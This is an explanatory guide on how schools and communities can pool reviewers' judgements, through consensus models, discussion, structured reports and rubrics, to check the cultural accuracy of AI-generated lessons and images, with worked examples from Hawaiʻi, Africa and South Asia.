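In a hypothetical example, nine teachers judge 200 statements about Hawaiian culture. Seven have just moved to Hawaiʻi and learned about it from the same films and guidebooks. The other two learned from people who know the culture. What the newcomers learned matches the answers Hawaiians would give on 70 per cent of the statements. Each teacher has a competence of 0.9, measured against what that teacher learned.

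Anders, Oravecz and Batchelder (2014), in *Cultural consensus theory for continuous responses*, worked out how much two people should agree when they have different sets of answers in mind. The expected agreement is the product of three numbers: the first person's fit to their own set, the second person's fit to theirs, and the correlation between the two sets. They proved this for answers on a continuous scale, but the same rule works here with the corrected match rate. Two sets that agree on 70 per cent of true-or-false statements have a corrected match rate of 2 × 0.7 − 1, or 0.4.

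| Pair of teachers | Number of pairs | Corrected match rate |
|---|---|---|
| Two newcomers | 21 | 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 |
| The two who know the culture | 1 | 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 |
| One newcomer and one who knows the culture | 14 | 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.324 |

The competences that best fit these 36 pairs are about 0.90 for each newcomer and 0.41 for each of the other two teachers. The method has ranked the teachers in the wrong order, because the newcomers' competence is 0.36 and the other two's is 0.9 when measured against the Hawaiian answers.

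The weighted vote then gives a more misleading result than a simple majority would. When all seven newcomers disagree with the two others, a simple count is seven to two, and a cautious reader might still consider the minority answer. The weighted odds favour the newcomers by more than 100 million to one, because the calculation treats their answers as seven separate pieces of evidence even though all seven come from the same films.

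A similar failure can happen without films. In the derivation, people who don't know an answer are equally likely to say "true" or "false", but a teacher who doesn't recognise a mistake in a worksheet will more often say it looks fine. If seven teachers tick "fine" for every item, they match perfectly and each gets a competence of 1. A school can reduce this problem by asking about specific statements, making about half of them false (the general-knowledge test had 19 true statements and 21 false ones), and allowing "I don't know".

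### Checking for a single shared culture

Users of the method normally check whether the group shares one set of answers. The program breaks the pattern of agreement into factors. If everybody shares the same answers, one factor, competence, should explain nearly all of the agreement. By convention, the first factor should be at least three times as large as the second, and everybody's estimated competence should be positive. In the test with 41 students, the first factor was about five times as large as the second.

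The room full of newcomers passes both checks. Its first factor is about 4.7 times as large as the second, and all nine competences are positive. If the newcomers' picture were unrelated to the Hawaiian one, the ratio would still be about 3.5 because there are so many newcomers, though the other two teachers' competences would be close to zero. If the original example instead had five newcomers and four people who know the culture, the ratio would fall to about 2.4 and the room would fail. The check is therefore better at detecting a large minority than a small one, so it works less well in a school where few teachers know the culture.

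The ratio can mislead even when a group is evenly split. Mueller and Veinott (2008), in *Cultural Mixture Modeling*, applied the method to 19 votes in the US Senate on issues of interest to trade unions. The first factor was 25 times as large as the second, which looks like overwhelming consensus. But more than half the senators had negative competences, because the two parties had voted in opposite directions. Checking for negative competences reveals the split in the Senate, but it doesn't reveal the newcomers, who agree with Hawaiians about most things.

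### Allowing more than one set of answers

Some newer methods don't assume that everyone shares the same answers. Mueller and Veinott's version sorts people into groups with different answer keys and looks for the number of groups that best explains the data without unnecessary complexity. It sorted the senators into two groups of Republicans and two made up almost entirely of Democrats, without using party membership. *A Formal Method for Detecting and Describing Cultural Complexity* (Lacy, Snodgrass and colleagues, 2018) offers another way to find subgroups, whether or not the researcher knows about them in advance.

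Mueller and Veinott also reanalysed interviews in which 24 Guatemalan women said whether each of 27 diseases needed hot or cold treatments. The original method had found no consensus, but the new analysis found two groups that agreed with each other about roughly half the diseases. For the rest, one group tended to prefer hot treatments for contagious diseases and cold ones for the others, while the other group did the opposite. A chatbot that reported either rule as "what Guatemalan women believe", or reported that they had no consistent beliefs, would misrepresent many of them.

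Gürkan and Suchow (2023), in *Harnessing Collective Intelligence Under a Lack of Cultural Consensus*, argue that such groups can each have their own "ground truth". If one group considers face tattoos taboo and another finds them stylish, averaging their views produces an opinion that nobody holds. Their extension also uses a neural network's representation of each item to predict answers that people have not yet given. This would help a school whose reviewers have time for only a few questions, though the predictions could reflect the network's own biases about the culture.

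These methods could separate the seven newcomers from the other two teachers, but they can't show which group knows Hawaiian culture. Somebody would have to find out where each group learned its answers, for instance by asking who taught them. The model that Anders and colleagues use also assigns each person to a single set of answers, but a teacher who grew up on the mainland and later studied with a kumu might draw on both sets.

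Another approach asks people to predict one another's answers. *A statistical model for aggregating judgments by incorporating peer predictions* (2017) points out that cultural consensus models need several questions, whereas this approach is suited to a single doubtful picture. One simple rule is to choose the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that more people give than the group predicted.

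Suppose two of the nine teachers say that a picture of an ʻohe kāpala is wrong. The seven newcomers see no problem and each predict that 5 per cent of the group will object. The two who know the object expect their colleagues to miss the error, so they each predict 25 per cent. The average prediction is about 9 per cent, but 22 per cent object, so the rule favours the two teachers' judgement. The Native Hawaiian teacher in Workshop 4 made this kind of prediction when expecting newcomers to use the outputs "without thinking twice".

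The rule can also pick a minority's answer when the minority is wrong. Two people with an eccentric theory about bamboo stamps may also know that hardly anybody agrees with them, and the rule would then pick their answer in the same way. Its result is a good reason to listen to a minority, but not enough to accept their answer without asking why they hold it.

### Consensus models applied to AI

Researchers have recently begun to apply cultural consensus theory to language models. In *Carefully Considering Culture*, Pothugunta and Lalor (2026) had ten models answer questions from the World Values Survey as if they were people from ten countries. With six prompts per model, this produced 60 sets of answers for each country. They then estimated one consensus from the models' answers and another from real respondents' answers.

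Three of the 12 subjects show how differently the comparison can turn out. The first two rows below are averages for five countries with high ethnic diversity, and the last is for five with low diversity:

| Subject | Consensus answers that matched people's | Agreement among models, compared with people |
|---|---|---|
| Religious values | 100% | Stronger |
| Science and technology | 36% | Stronger |
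| Happiness and wellbeing | 36% | Weaker |

On religion, the models reached the same consensus as people but exaggerated how widely people share it. On science and technology, the models agreed with one another more than people did, but mostly on answers that differed from people's. As in the newcomers' problem, anyone who treated the models as a panel of local experts would have been confident in the wrong answers.

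Pothugunta and Lalor also compared individual models with human respondents and found that some models had higher competence on certain subjects. They warn that higher competence means only that a model's answers were closer to the majority's, not that the model had more knowledge of the culture. A person with an unusual but well-informed view would score badly. The models date from 2025 or earlier. Their 60 sets of answers are also far from independent, since each model supplied six, so some of the apparent consensus may be agreement between sets from the same model.

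*Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement* (2026) applied the single-culture check to panels that were even less independent. For each of 20 countries, one model played four characters, who judged 310 moral dilemmas. All 20 panels passed easily, with a first factor typically more than 20 times as large as the second. This supports the paper's claim that the characters share a coherent view, but it is not evidence that people in the country hold that view. With the smaller of two models, pairs of characters gave the same answer 95.2 per cent of the time. By the formula for true-or-false questions, that would make the average competence about 0.95, even though nobody from the countries had answered any questions.

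### Letting reviewers discuss their verdicts

The two teachers who recognise the bamboo stamp would be outvoted by the other seven, but they might persuade them by explaining what is wrong with the picture. *Toward Cultural Alignment* gave its reviewers a chance to persuade each other. The representatives first scored the stories alone, and then each community held three discussions of about two hours.

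In the first discussion, people covered stories they broadly agreed on, to establish a shared vocabulary. In the second, they discussed stories they had disagreed on. They could go back to details they had missed, explain their reasoning, and keep or revise their interpretation. In the last session, they compared the strongest and weakest stories in the set.

Discussion should help most when somebody points out a fact that others can check. One story for the AmaXhosa treated umxhentso, a traditional dance, as a food. A reviewer who had skimmed past the word would probably change their mind without any pressure once somebody pointed out the error.

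A change of mind is harder to interpret when the complaint is less definite. An AmaXhosa participant described one story as something "anybody from any culture could narrate". A colleague who had liked the story might come to see how generic it was, or might simply not want to argue. In the room full of newcomers, the same reluctance to argue could lead the two knowledgeable teachers to give in to the other seven.

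The African study can't show which effect was stronger. All five communities held discussions, so there was no comparison group without them, and the researchers used the sessions mainly to develop their list of faults. The representatives had also met earlier to discuss where they agreed and disagreed on their practice stories. They scored the main stories individually, but some of the agreement in those scores may reflect what they learned from one another in training.

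A school can learn more from its discussions by having people write down a verdict and a reason before and after each one. A reviewer who writes "I didn't know umxhentso was a dance" has learned something, while one who switches to the majority's view without being able to say why has probably just conformed. The school could also include a few statements with known answers and see whether people get more of them right after talking.

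Any calculation of competence should use the verdicts from before the discussion. If nine people talk until they all agree, every pair matches on every verdict and everyone's estimated competence is 1, even if they are wrong and have just adopted the most forceful person's opinion.

### Reporting each group's verdict separately

A school can also leave the disagreement unresolved and report what each group thought. *Cultural Theories of Postpartum Bleeding in Matlab, Bangladesh* (Sibley, Hruschka and colleagues, 2009) shows how much a single figure can leave out. The researchers asked 149 people 234 yes-or-no questions about bleeding after birth. The respondents were 14 skilled birth attendants (such as doctors, nurses and midwives), 37 traditional attendants and 98 other women.

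The researchers left out the skilled attendants when they tested for a shared culture. The remaining 135 people passed both checks, with a first factor more than five times as large as the second and no negative competences. The skilled attendants' answers to some questions were very different. The last column below combines all three groups in proportion to their size:

| Question | Skilled attendants saying yes | Traditional attendants saying yes | Other women saying yes | Everybody combined |
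|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are malevolent spirits a cause of excessive, life-threatening bleeding? | 0% | 78% | 84% | 75% |
| Is a retained placenta a cause of forceful bleeding? | 93% | 32% | 37% | 41% |

The combined figure for spirits doesn't show that no skilled attendant said yes. Which group's answers matter depends on what the output claims, because consensus among the women is excellent evidence of what they believe but poor evidence of what causes a haemorrhage. If a chatbot writes that many women in Matlab attribute severe bleeding to spirits, the women's answers support it. If it writes that spirits cause the bleeding, or that a retained placenta does not, the skilled attendants' answers show that the advice is dangerous.

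Splitting people into groups isn't always worthwhile. The skilled attendants differed significantly from the other women on only 20 of the 234 questions, and the traditional attendants on none. A report could combine the traditional attendants with the other women and lose little information, and list the skilled attendants separately only where their answers differed.

A useful report on the picture of the ʻohe kāpala would say, "Two teachers have made one of these stamps, and both say the picture is wrong. The other seven had never seen one and noticed no problem." A reader can act on this without any estimate of the teachers' competence. "Seven out of nine teachers approved" is also accurate, but it doesn't help the reader. For a question about offence, the report should group people by whether they belong to the culture rather than by whether they know the object.

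When a group has only a few reviewers, the report should give the number of people and their reasons. "100 per cent of Hawaiian reviewers objected" sounds like a finding about Hawaiians, but it may describe two colleagues. At a small school, everybody may also know who those two are. A teacher who would criticise a popular worksheet anonymously may keep quiet if the report makes their vote obvious, so the school should ask the reviewers before publishing the breakdown.

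## Running a shared review and deciding what to do with the output

A school can report separately on the two teachers who know the ʻohe kāpala and the seven who don't, but only if somebody wrote down who judged the picture and the reasons they gave. Those notes also help a colleague who finds the picture in a shared folder a year later, when the people who objected may have left or forgotten their reasons.

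### What to write down

A good record lets somebody else repeat the request, find the passage and check the objection. The example below shows how a teacher might fill in a record for the pineapple puzzle. The prompt and the puzzle are real, but the teacher is invented, and the dissent is modelled on what teachers said in Workshop 2.

| Entry | Pineapple puzzle |
|---|---|
| Prompt | "Generate a math puzzle for 5th graders in Honolulu, Hawaii" |
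| Model and date | ChatGPT or Gemini, March 2025 |
| Intended use | Algebra worksheet, with no lesson on the plantations |
| Passage | "Malia and her friends went pineapple picking", and the total of 28 |
| Suspected faults | (a) Wrong arithmetic; (b) superficial detail; (c) possibly offensive |
| Reasons | (a) Kai would have 4.8 pineapples. (b) Visitors associate pineapples with Hawaiʻi, and little else in the puzzle is local. (c) The plantations played a part in colonisation. |
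| Better version | Change the total to 29. Have the children harvest kalo, if pupils here do that. |
| Reviewer | Has taught fifth grade in Honolulu for six years; not Hawaiian |
| Confidence | (a) Certain; (b) fairly sure; (c) unsure, ask a Hawaiian colleague |
| Dissent | One colleague sees no bias in the pineapples |
| Decision | Correct before use |

The entry for the model is vague because Zhao and colleagues don't say which chatbot wrote the puzzle. Anyone who wants to know whether its current version still chooses pineapples would have to test both chatbots. The teacher gives each fault its own confidence level because the question of offence needs further review and the arithmetic doesn't.

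The "better version" entry comes from *WeAudit* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a tool for reporting faults in AI outputs. It asked users to describe what they saw, why it could be harmful and to whom, and what the output would look like without the problem. The AI developers consulted did not necessarily plan to make the changes users suggested, but the suggestions helped them understand the objections.

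Reviewers can describe their background briefly. WeAudit users could tick a box to show that a fault concerned their own identity or people they knew. One developer liked this because it avoided collecting detailed personal data. At a small school, a reviewer's note such as "I have carved one of these stamps" is more useful and less intrusive than a form about ancestry.

The school should also log the outputs in which nobody found a fault, even in one line each. Otherwise nobody can tell whether ten reports about pineapples came from 12 puzzles or 1,200. Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026), in *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, interviewed four people who evaluate AI systems for a living, and these evaluators also wanted to know what an audit had covered and whether they could reproduce its findings. In another part of that research, 71 people tested shopping chatbots with AI assistance and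 often accepted the AI's draft assessments and reports with little change. Reviewers should therefore write their own reasons before they let a chatbot tidy the wording.

### Who looks first

The teacher who requested the output can check it first and handle anything that requires no cultural knowledge. The teacher should refer the output to a more experienced reviewer if they can't tell whether a detail belongs to the culture, or if two reviewers still disagree after reading each other's reasons. Anything about a ceremony or restricted knowledge, and any material that many classes will use, should go straight to the more experienced reviewer.

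Zhao and colleagues recommend letting newcomers start with simpler tasks, watch experienced reviewers, and take on more as they earn trust. A community could divide the work by type, with newcomers checking facts and experts interpreting, or by how serious the problem is. Dividing it by type seems easier to run, since a newcomer can tell that a date needs checking without knowing how much harm a wrong one would do.

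### The system designed for Hawaiʻi

Zhao and colleagues combined the teachers' ideas into a design for a browser extension that would work with several chatbots. If a teacher who had just moved to Hawaiʻi asked a chatbot to explain a proverb, the extension would find related sources and show the genealogy of each one.

If the explanation looked wrong, the teacher could flag it and describe the problem. The report would go into a shared database, linked to the same reviewer's earlier reports and marked if a cultural expert had confirmed it. A teacher who was unsure could search the database for similar cases, or flag the passage and have the system send it to a more experienced member of the community. Students could also flag passages and read reports. The database and the sources would stay on local computers to protect the community's data sovereignty.

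There seems to be no published trial of the Hawaiʻi design. *MonitrLLM* (2026) describes a later system for communities that want to evaluate chatbots. The system collects ordinary conversations, along with what users were trying to do and how well it went. The paper does not test the Hawaiʻi design.

A trial would have to show that enough experts answer the cases sent to them, and that teachers file reports even though the database starts out empty. The design is mainly for text, so it would be less useful for the picture of the bamboo stamp.

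### What happened when people used WeAudit

WeAudit has some of the same parts, including structured reports and a shared forum, and Deng and colleagues did test it. Forty-five students at a US university used it to look for harmful biases in images generated by Stable Diffusion. The study lasted three weeks, but the students did most of the work in one session, auditing alone for 40 minutes and then holding a group discussion. Commenting on the forum was optional for the rest of the study, and 17 students did so.

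The students filed 164 reports, 74 per cent of which compared pictures from different prompts. One student from Pakistan saw nothing wrong with the pictures of "Pakistani people" until seeing them beside those of "Indian people", which were of much better quality. All the students had the side-by-side view, so the study can't show how many faults they would have found without it.

WeAudit also offered 50 worked examples from earlier expert audits. Students who opened more of them filed more reports for each prompt they tried (a correlation of 0.77), but those who read many often submitted close variations on what they had read. Of the 205 labels for affected groups, 69 per cent were race or gender. Newcomers who read a school database full of pineapple reports could likewise end up looking mostly for pineapples. One remedy is to list subjects that nobody has examined yet, as WeAudit did.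 One student chose disability because the tool listed it as underexplored.

Deng and colleagues then asked 84 online workers whether they could understand why each reporter considered the output harmful. On average, 80 per cent could. When many could not, the usual reason was unclear writing. But in a few cases, most workers failed to see a harm that everybody on the research team understood. The researchers suspect, but did not confirm, that those reporters belonged to groups with few members among the workers. If most colleagues don't understand a report, the school should first ask the reporter to explain it again, and then send it to somebody who knows the subject, rather than dismiss it by vote.

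None of this measures how often the reports were right. The organisers had asked the students to find harm, and a reader can understand an objection without agreeing with it. The study does suggest a way to divide the work. Seven of the nine most active commenters had filed only one or two reports, so someone who dislikes looking for faults may still be a good second reader.

### Turning judgements into a checklist

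A school that reviews the same kind of output every week may want a rubric, a fixed list of criteria. In *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics*, Johnson, Sudharsan and colleagues (2026) wrote rubrics with three groups: ten blind or low-vision people in the UK, and nine people from Tamil Nadu and eight from Kerala, two states in southern India. Each group discussed two objects that matter to its members. In online workshops, people looked at real and generated pictures of each object, or heard descriptions of them. They said which pictures they would show the public and why, then named the most important features.

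The researchers turned the answers into yes-or-no criteria. For example, a guide cane, which a blind person uses to detect obstacles, must be a long stick with white sections and a tip. It must not have a crooked handle or look like a wooden walking stick, which is used mostly by sighted people. A picture passes only if it meets every criterion.

When a researcher applied the rubrics to the workshop pictures, the results matched what most participants thought for over 80 per cent of the pictures. This is a weak test because the same pictures and opinions had shaped the rubrics. The participants disagreed with each other on a third of the pictures.

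Johnson and colleagues then generated 50 new pictures of each object with five models. A researcher and an AI judge, GPT-4o, both applied the rubrics. The last column below, calculated from the published rates, shows the share of pictures approved by the AI judge that the researcher also approved.

| Object | Researcher approved | AI judge approved | Overall agreement | AI approvals that the researcher shared |
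|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guide cane | 40% | 44% | 84% | 77% |
| Kasavu saree (Kerala) | 12% | 21% | 88% | 50% |
| Mridangam, a drum (Tamil Nadu) | 10% | 21% | 84% | 36% |
| Pallanguzhi, a board game (Tamil Nadu) | 18% | 12% | 78% | 33% |
| Braille notetaker | 8% | 20% | 82% | 25% |
| Chundan Vallam, a racing boat (Kerala) | 0% | 17% | 83% | 0% |

Overall agreement looks good throughout, but mostly because nearly all the pictures were bad and the judge rejected most of them. For the braille notetaker, the researcher approved about 4 of the 50 pictures. The judge approved about 10, including only 2 or 3 of those 4. If a teacher used every picture the judge approved, about three in four would be wrong.

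The AI judge did well on obvious features, such as whether a cane was white (98 per cent agreement), and badly on shapes and materials, such as whether the raised dots formed valid braille (39 per cent). A person using the same list could do much better, so its failures are not a reason to reject rubrics.

Who writes the rubric also matters. When GPT-4o wrote one for the notetaker, it required a display for visual feedback, which is useless to a blind person. Its rubric for the saree was much closer to the community's.

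### What a fixed score leaves out

*The Case for "Thick Evaluations" of Cultural Representation in AI* argues that checklists and scores work for physical objects but lose much of what a picture means to people. The word "thick" comes from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. A thin description of a wink is "somebody closed one eye", while a thick description includes what the wink meant to the people who exchanged it.

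The argument is based on workshops with 11 people in Pakistan, 11 in Sri Lanka and 15 in India. Participants first wrote prompts about their own lives, such as Punjabi women in front of a mosque in Lahore, and commented alone on the resulting pictures. They then met for about four hours to discuss the pictures and try new prompts. The researchers left "good representation" undefined so that the participants could decide what it meant.

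Some of the objections would fit easily on a checklist. For example, Sri Lanka has only one Lotus Tower, so a picture of it is either right or wrong. Other objections depended on how people behave. An Indian participant objected to a picture of boating at a gurudwara, a Sikh place of worship, saying nobody would do that there. Some people could say only that a picture had the wrong "vibe".

The participants also disagreed about what the pictures should show. One asked whether they wanted Pakistani streets without electricity poles, which would look better but be less accurate. Another argued that pictures of Pakistani women should show the traditional clothes most of them wear. A third replied that one picture in four could show a woman from "a modern society". This proposal concerns a set of pictures, so nobody could apply it by scoring them one at a time.

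Rubrics can include some of these preferences. Real braille notetakers may have braille or ordinary keyboards, but the blind participants in the UK preferred pictures with braille keys, partly because the keys emphasise a culture of touch. Johnson and colleagues learned this through discussion, so a rubric can start from a thick evaluation.

The two approaches differ most in how they handle disagreement. Johnson and colleagues left out criteria that participants strongly disputed, such as whether a guide cane may have red tape. They acknowledge that this could reinforce the dominant view. If a school in Hawaiʻi followed the same rule, it might drop the criterion "no pineapples" because a few teachers see no bias in them, and the puzzle would then pass once its sum was corrected. In a discussion, the objection would at least reach the teacher who has to decide.

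Discussion also has serious drawbacks. The South Asian workshops took nearly 150 hours of participants' time, and a different group might have reached different conclusions about the same pictures. Nobody can check a "vibe", and a newcomer can't learn from one. The researchers accept that their method is hard to scale and recommend using it alongside thinner ones. They have not tested whether the method leads to better decisions.

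It makes sense for a school to discuss a few examples of each kind of material first, then write a short checklist of the points people agree on, with space for objections that don't fit. Disputed points can stay on the list as questions. Reviewers who ask "Does it use pineapples, and if so, why?" would catch the puzzle without banning a lesson about plantations.

### Who is in charge and who does the work

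The Hawaiʻi teachers agreed that the community should control a shared system but disagreed about what that meant. Those in Workshop 4 favoured oversight by state education officials, such as those in the Office of Hawaiian Education. Those in Workshop 3 wanted no government or political involvement, and those in Workshop 1 were interested in letting each school run its own system.

A state office could pay reviewers and share their expertise with schools where nobody knows what an ʻohe kāpala looks like. But teachers who already keep their lessons offline for fear of misuse may not want to send material to a central database. If schools ran their own reviews, they would keep control of their records but repeat one another's work. They could reduce the repetition by using the same form and sharing only the reports they choose.

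The state may get involved. A Hawaii State Legislature bill (2026) proposed a task force on AI in education whose work would include standards for bias testing and audits.

Unpaid work is a problem at every level. Some of the Hawaiʻi teachers felt they had to "double-check" every AI response, which can use up the time a chatbot was supposed to save. Suppose a worksheet takes 30 minutes to write by hand, or 5 minutes with a chatbot plus 10 to check. At the school where 40 teachers each make three worksheets a week, the chatbot would save 30 hours a week if every worksheet were usable. If a third of them also need 15 minutes from one of the two colleagues who know the culture, the school still saves 20 hours, but those two lose five hours each. The school should give them that time back from other duties or pay them for it.

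Paying people per report would be unfair, because the WeAudit students tried an average of five sets of prompts for every report they filed, and some who filed few reports wrote especially valuable ones. Pay can also differ between countries. Johnson and colleagues paid participants £75 in the UK and 500 rupees, less than £5 at the time, in India.

### Choosing what to do with one output

The Hawaiʻi teachers rarely talked about changing the chatbots themselves. They wanted help with decisions such as whether a lesson plan suited their class. For a single output, a teacher has five main choices:

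| Choice | When it is reasonable | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Use it | Somebody has checked the important facts, and any remaining doubt is about something harmless | A puzzle about sharing books, with correct sums |
| Correct it | The doubts concern a few details that the teacher can fix, confirm or remove | The account of Captain Cook, with the kidnapping and the diseases added |
| Use it in class as an example of a fault | Reviewers are sure of the fault and can explain it | The moʻolelo that wrongly includes Māui capturing the sun |
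| Discard it | The main content is in doubt, or there are doubts throughout | A picture of an ʻohe kāpala that nobody available can check |
| Stop using AI for the task | The fault keeps returning despite precise requests, or the community does not want AI to do this | Writing a Welcome to Country |

The less a lesson would lose without a detail, the less doubt is needed to justify removing it. A teacher who is only slightly worried about the pineapples can replace them without making the algebra worse. But Cook's kidnapping attempt helps explain his death. If somebody doubts that it happened, the teacher should check the historical evidence before changing anything, because routinely deleting whatever people question would itself lead to erasure.

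A teacher needs more certainty to use a faulty output in class than to discard it, because using it means telling pupils what is wrong. Teenagers can help review outputs. Solyst and Peng (2025), in *Investigating Youth AI Auditing*, report that 17 teenagers made useful observations about image generators and search tools with the help of guided discussions and an auditing tool. The teenagers drew on their hobbies, identities and knowledge of trends.

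A general warning about AI may not be enough. *From Superficial Outputs to Superficial Learning* (2025) describes a study in which students who had learned about chatbots' limits on a university course still tended to check answers less carefully because the answers sounded authoritative and detailed. The correction should therefore appear on the same page as the fault. One Hawaiʻi teacher wanted a "very blatant warning signal" for the same reason.

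The decision to stop using AI for a task should normally be based on how many of a series of outputs the school has had to discard, which it can count from the log. With the times assumed above, a worksheet takes 15 minutes to generate and check, and a discarded one takes another 30 because the teacher has to write it by hand. The chatbot therefore stops saving the teacher time once half the worksheets are discarded. Colleagues' help adds an average of 5 minutes per worksheet, so the school as a whole stops saving time once a third are discarded.
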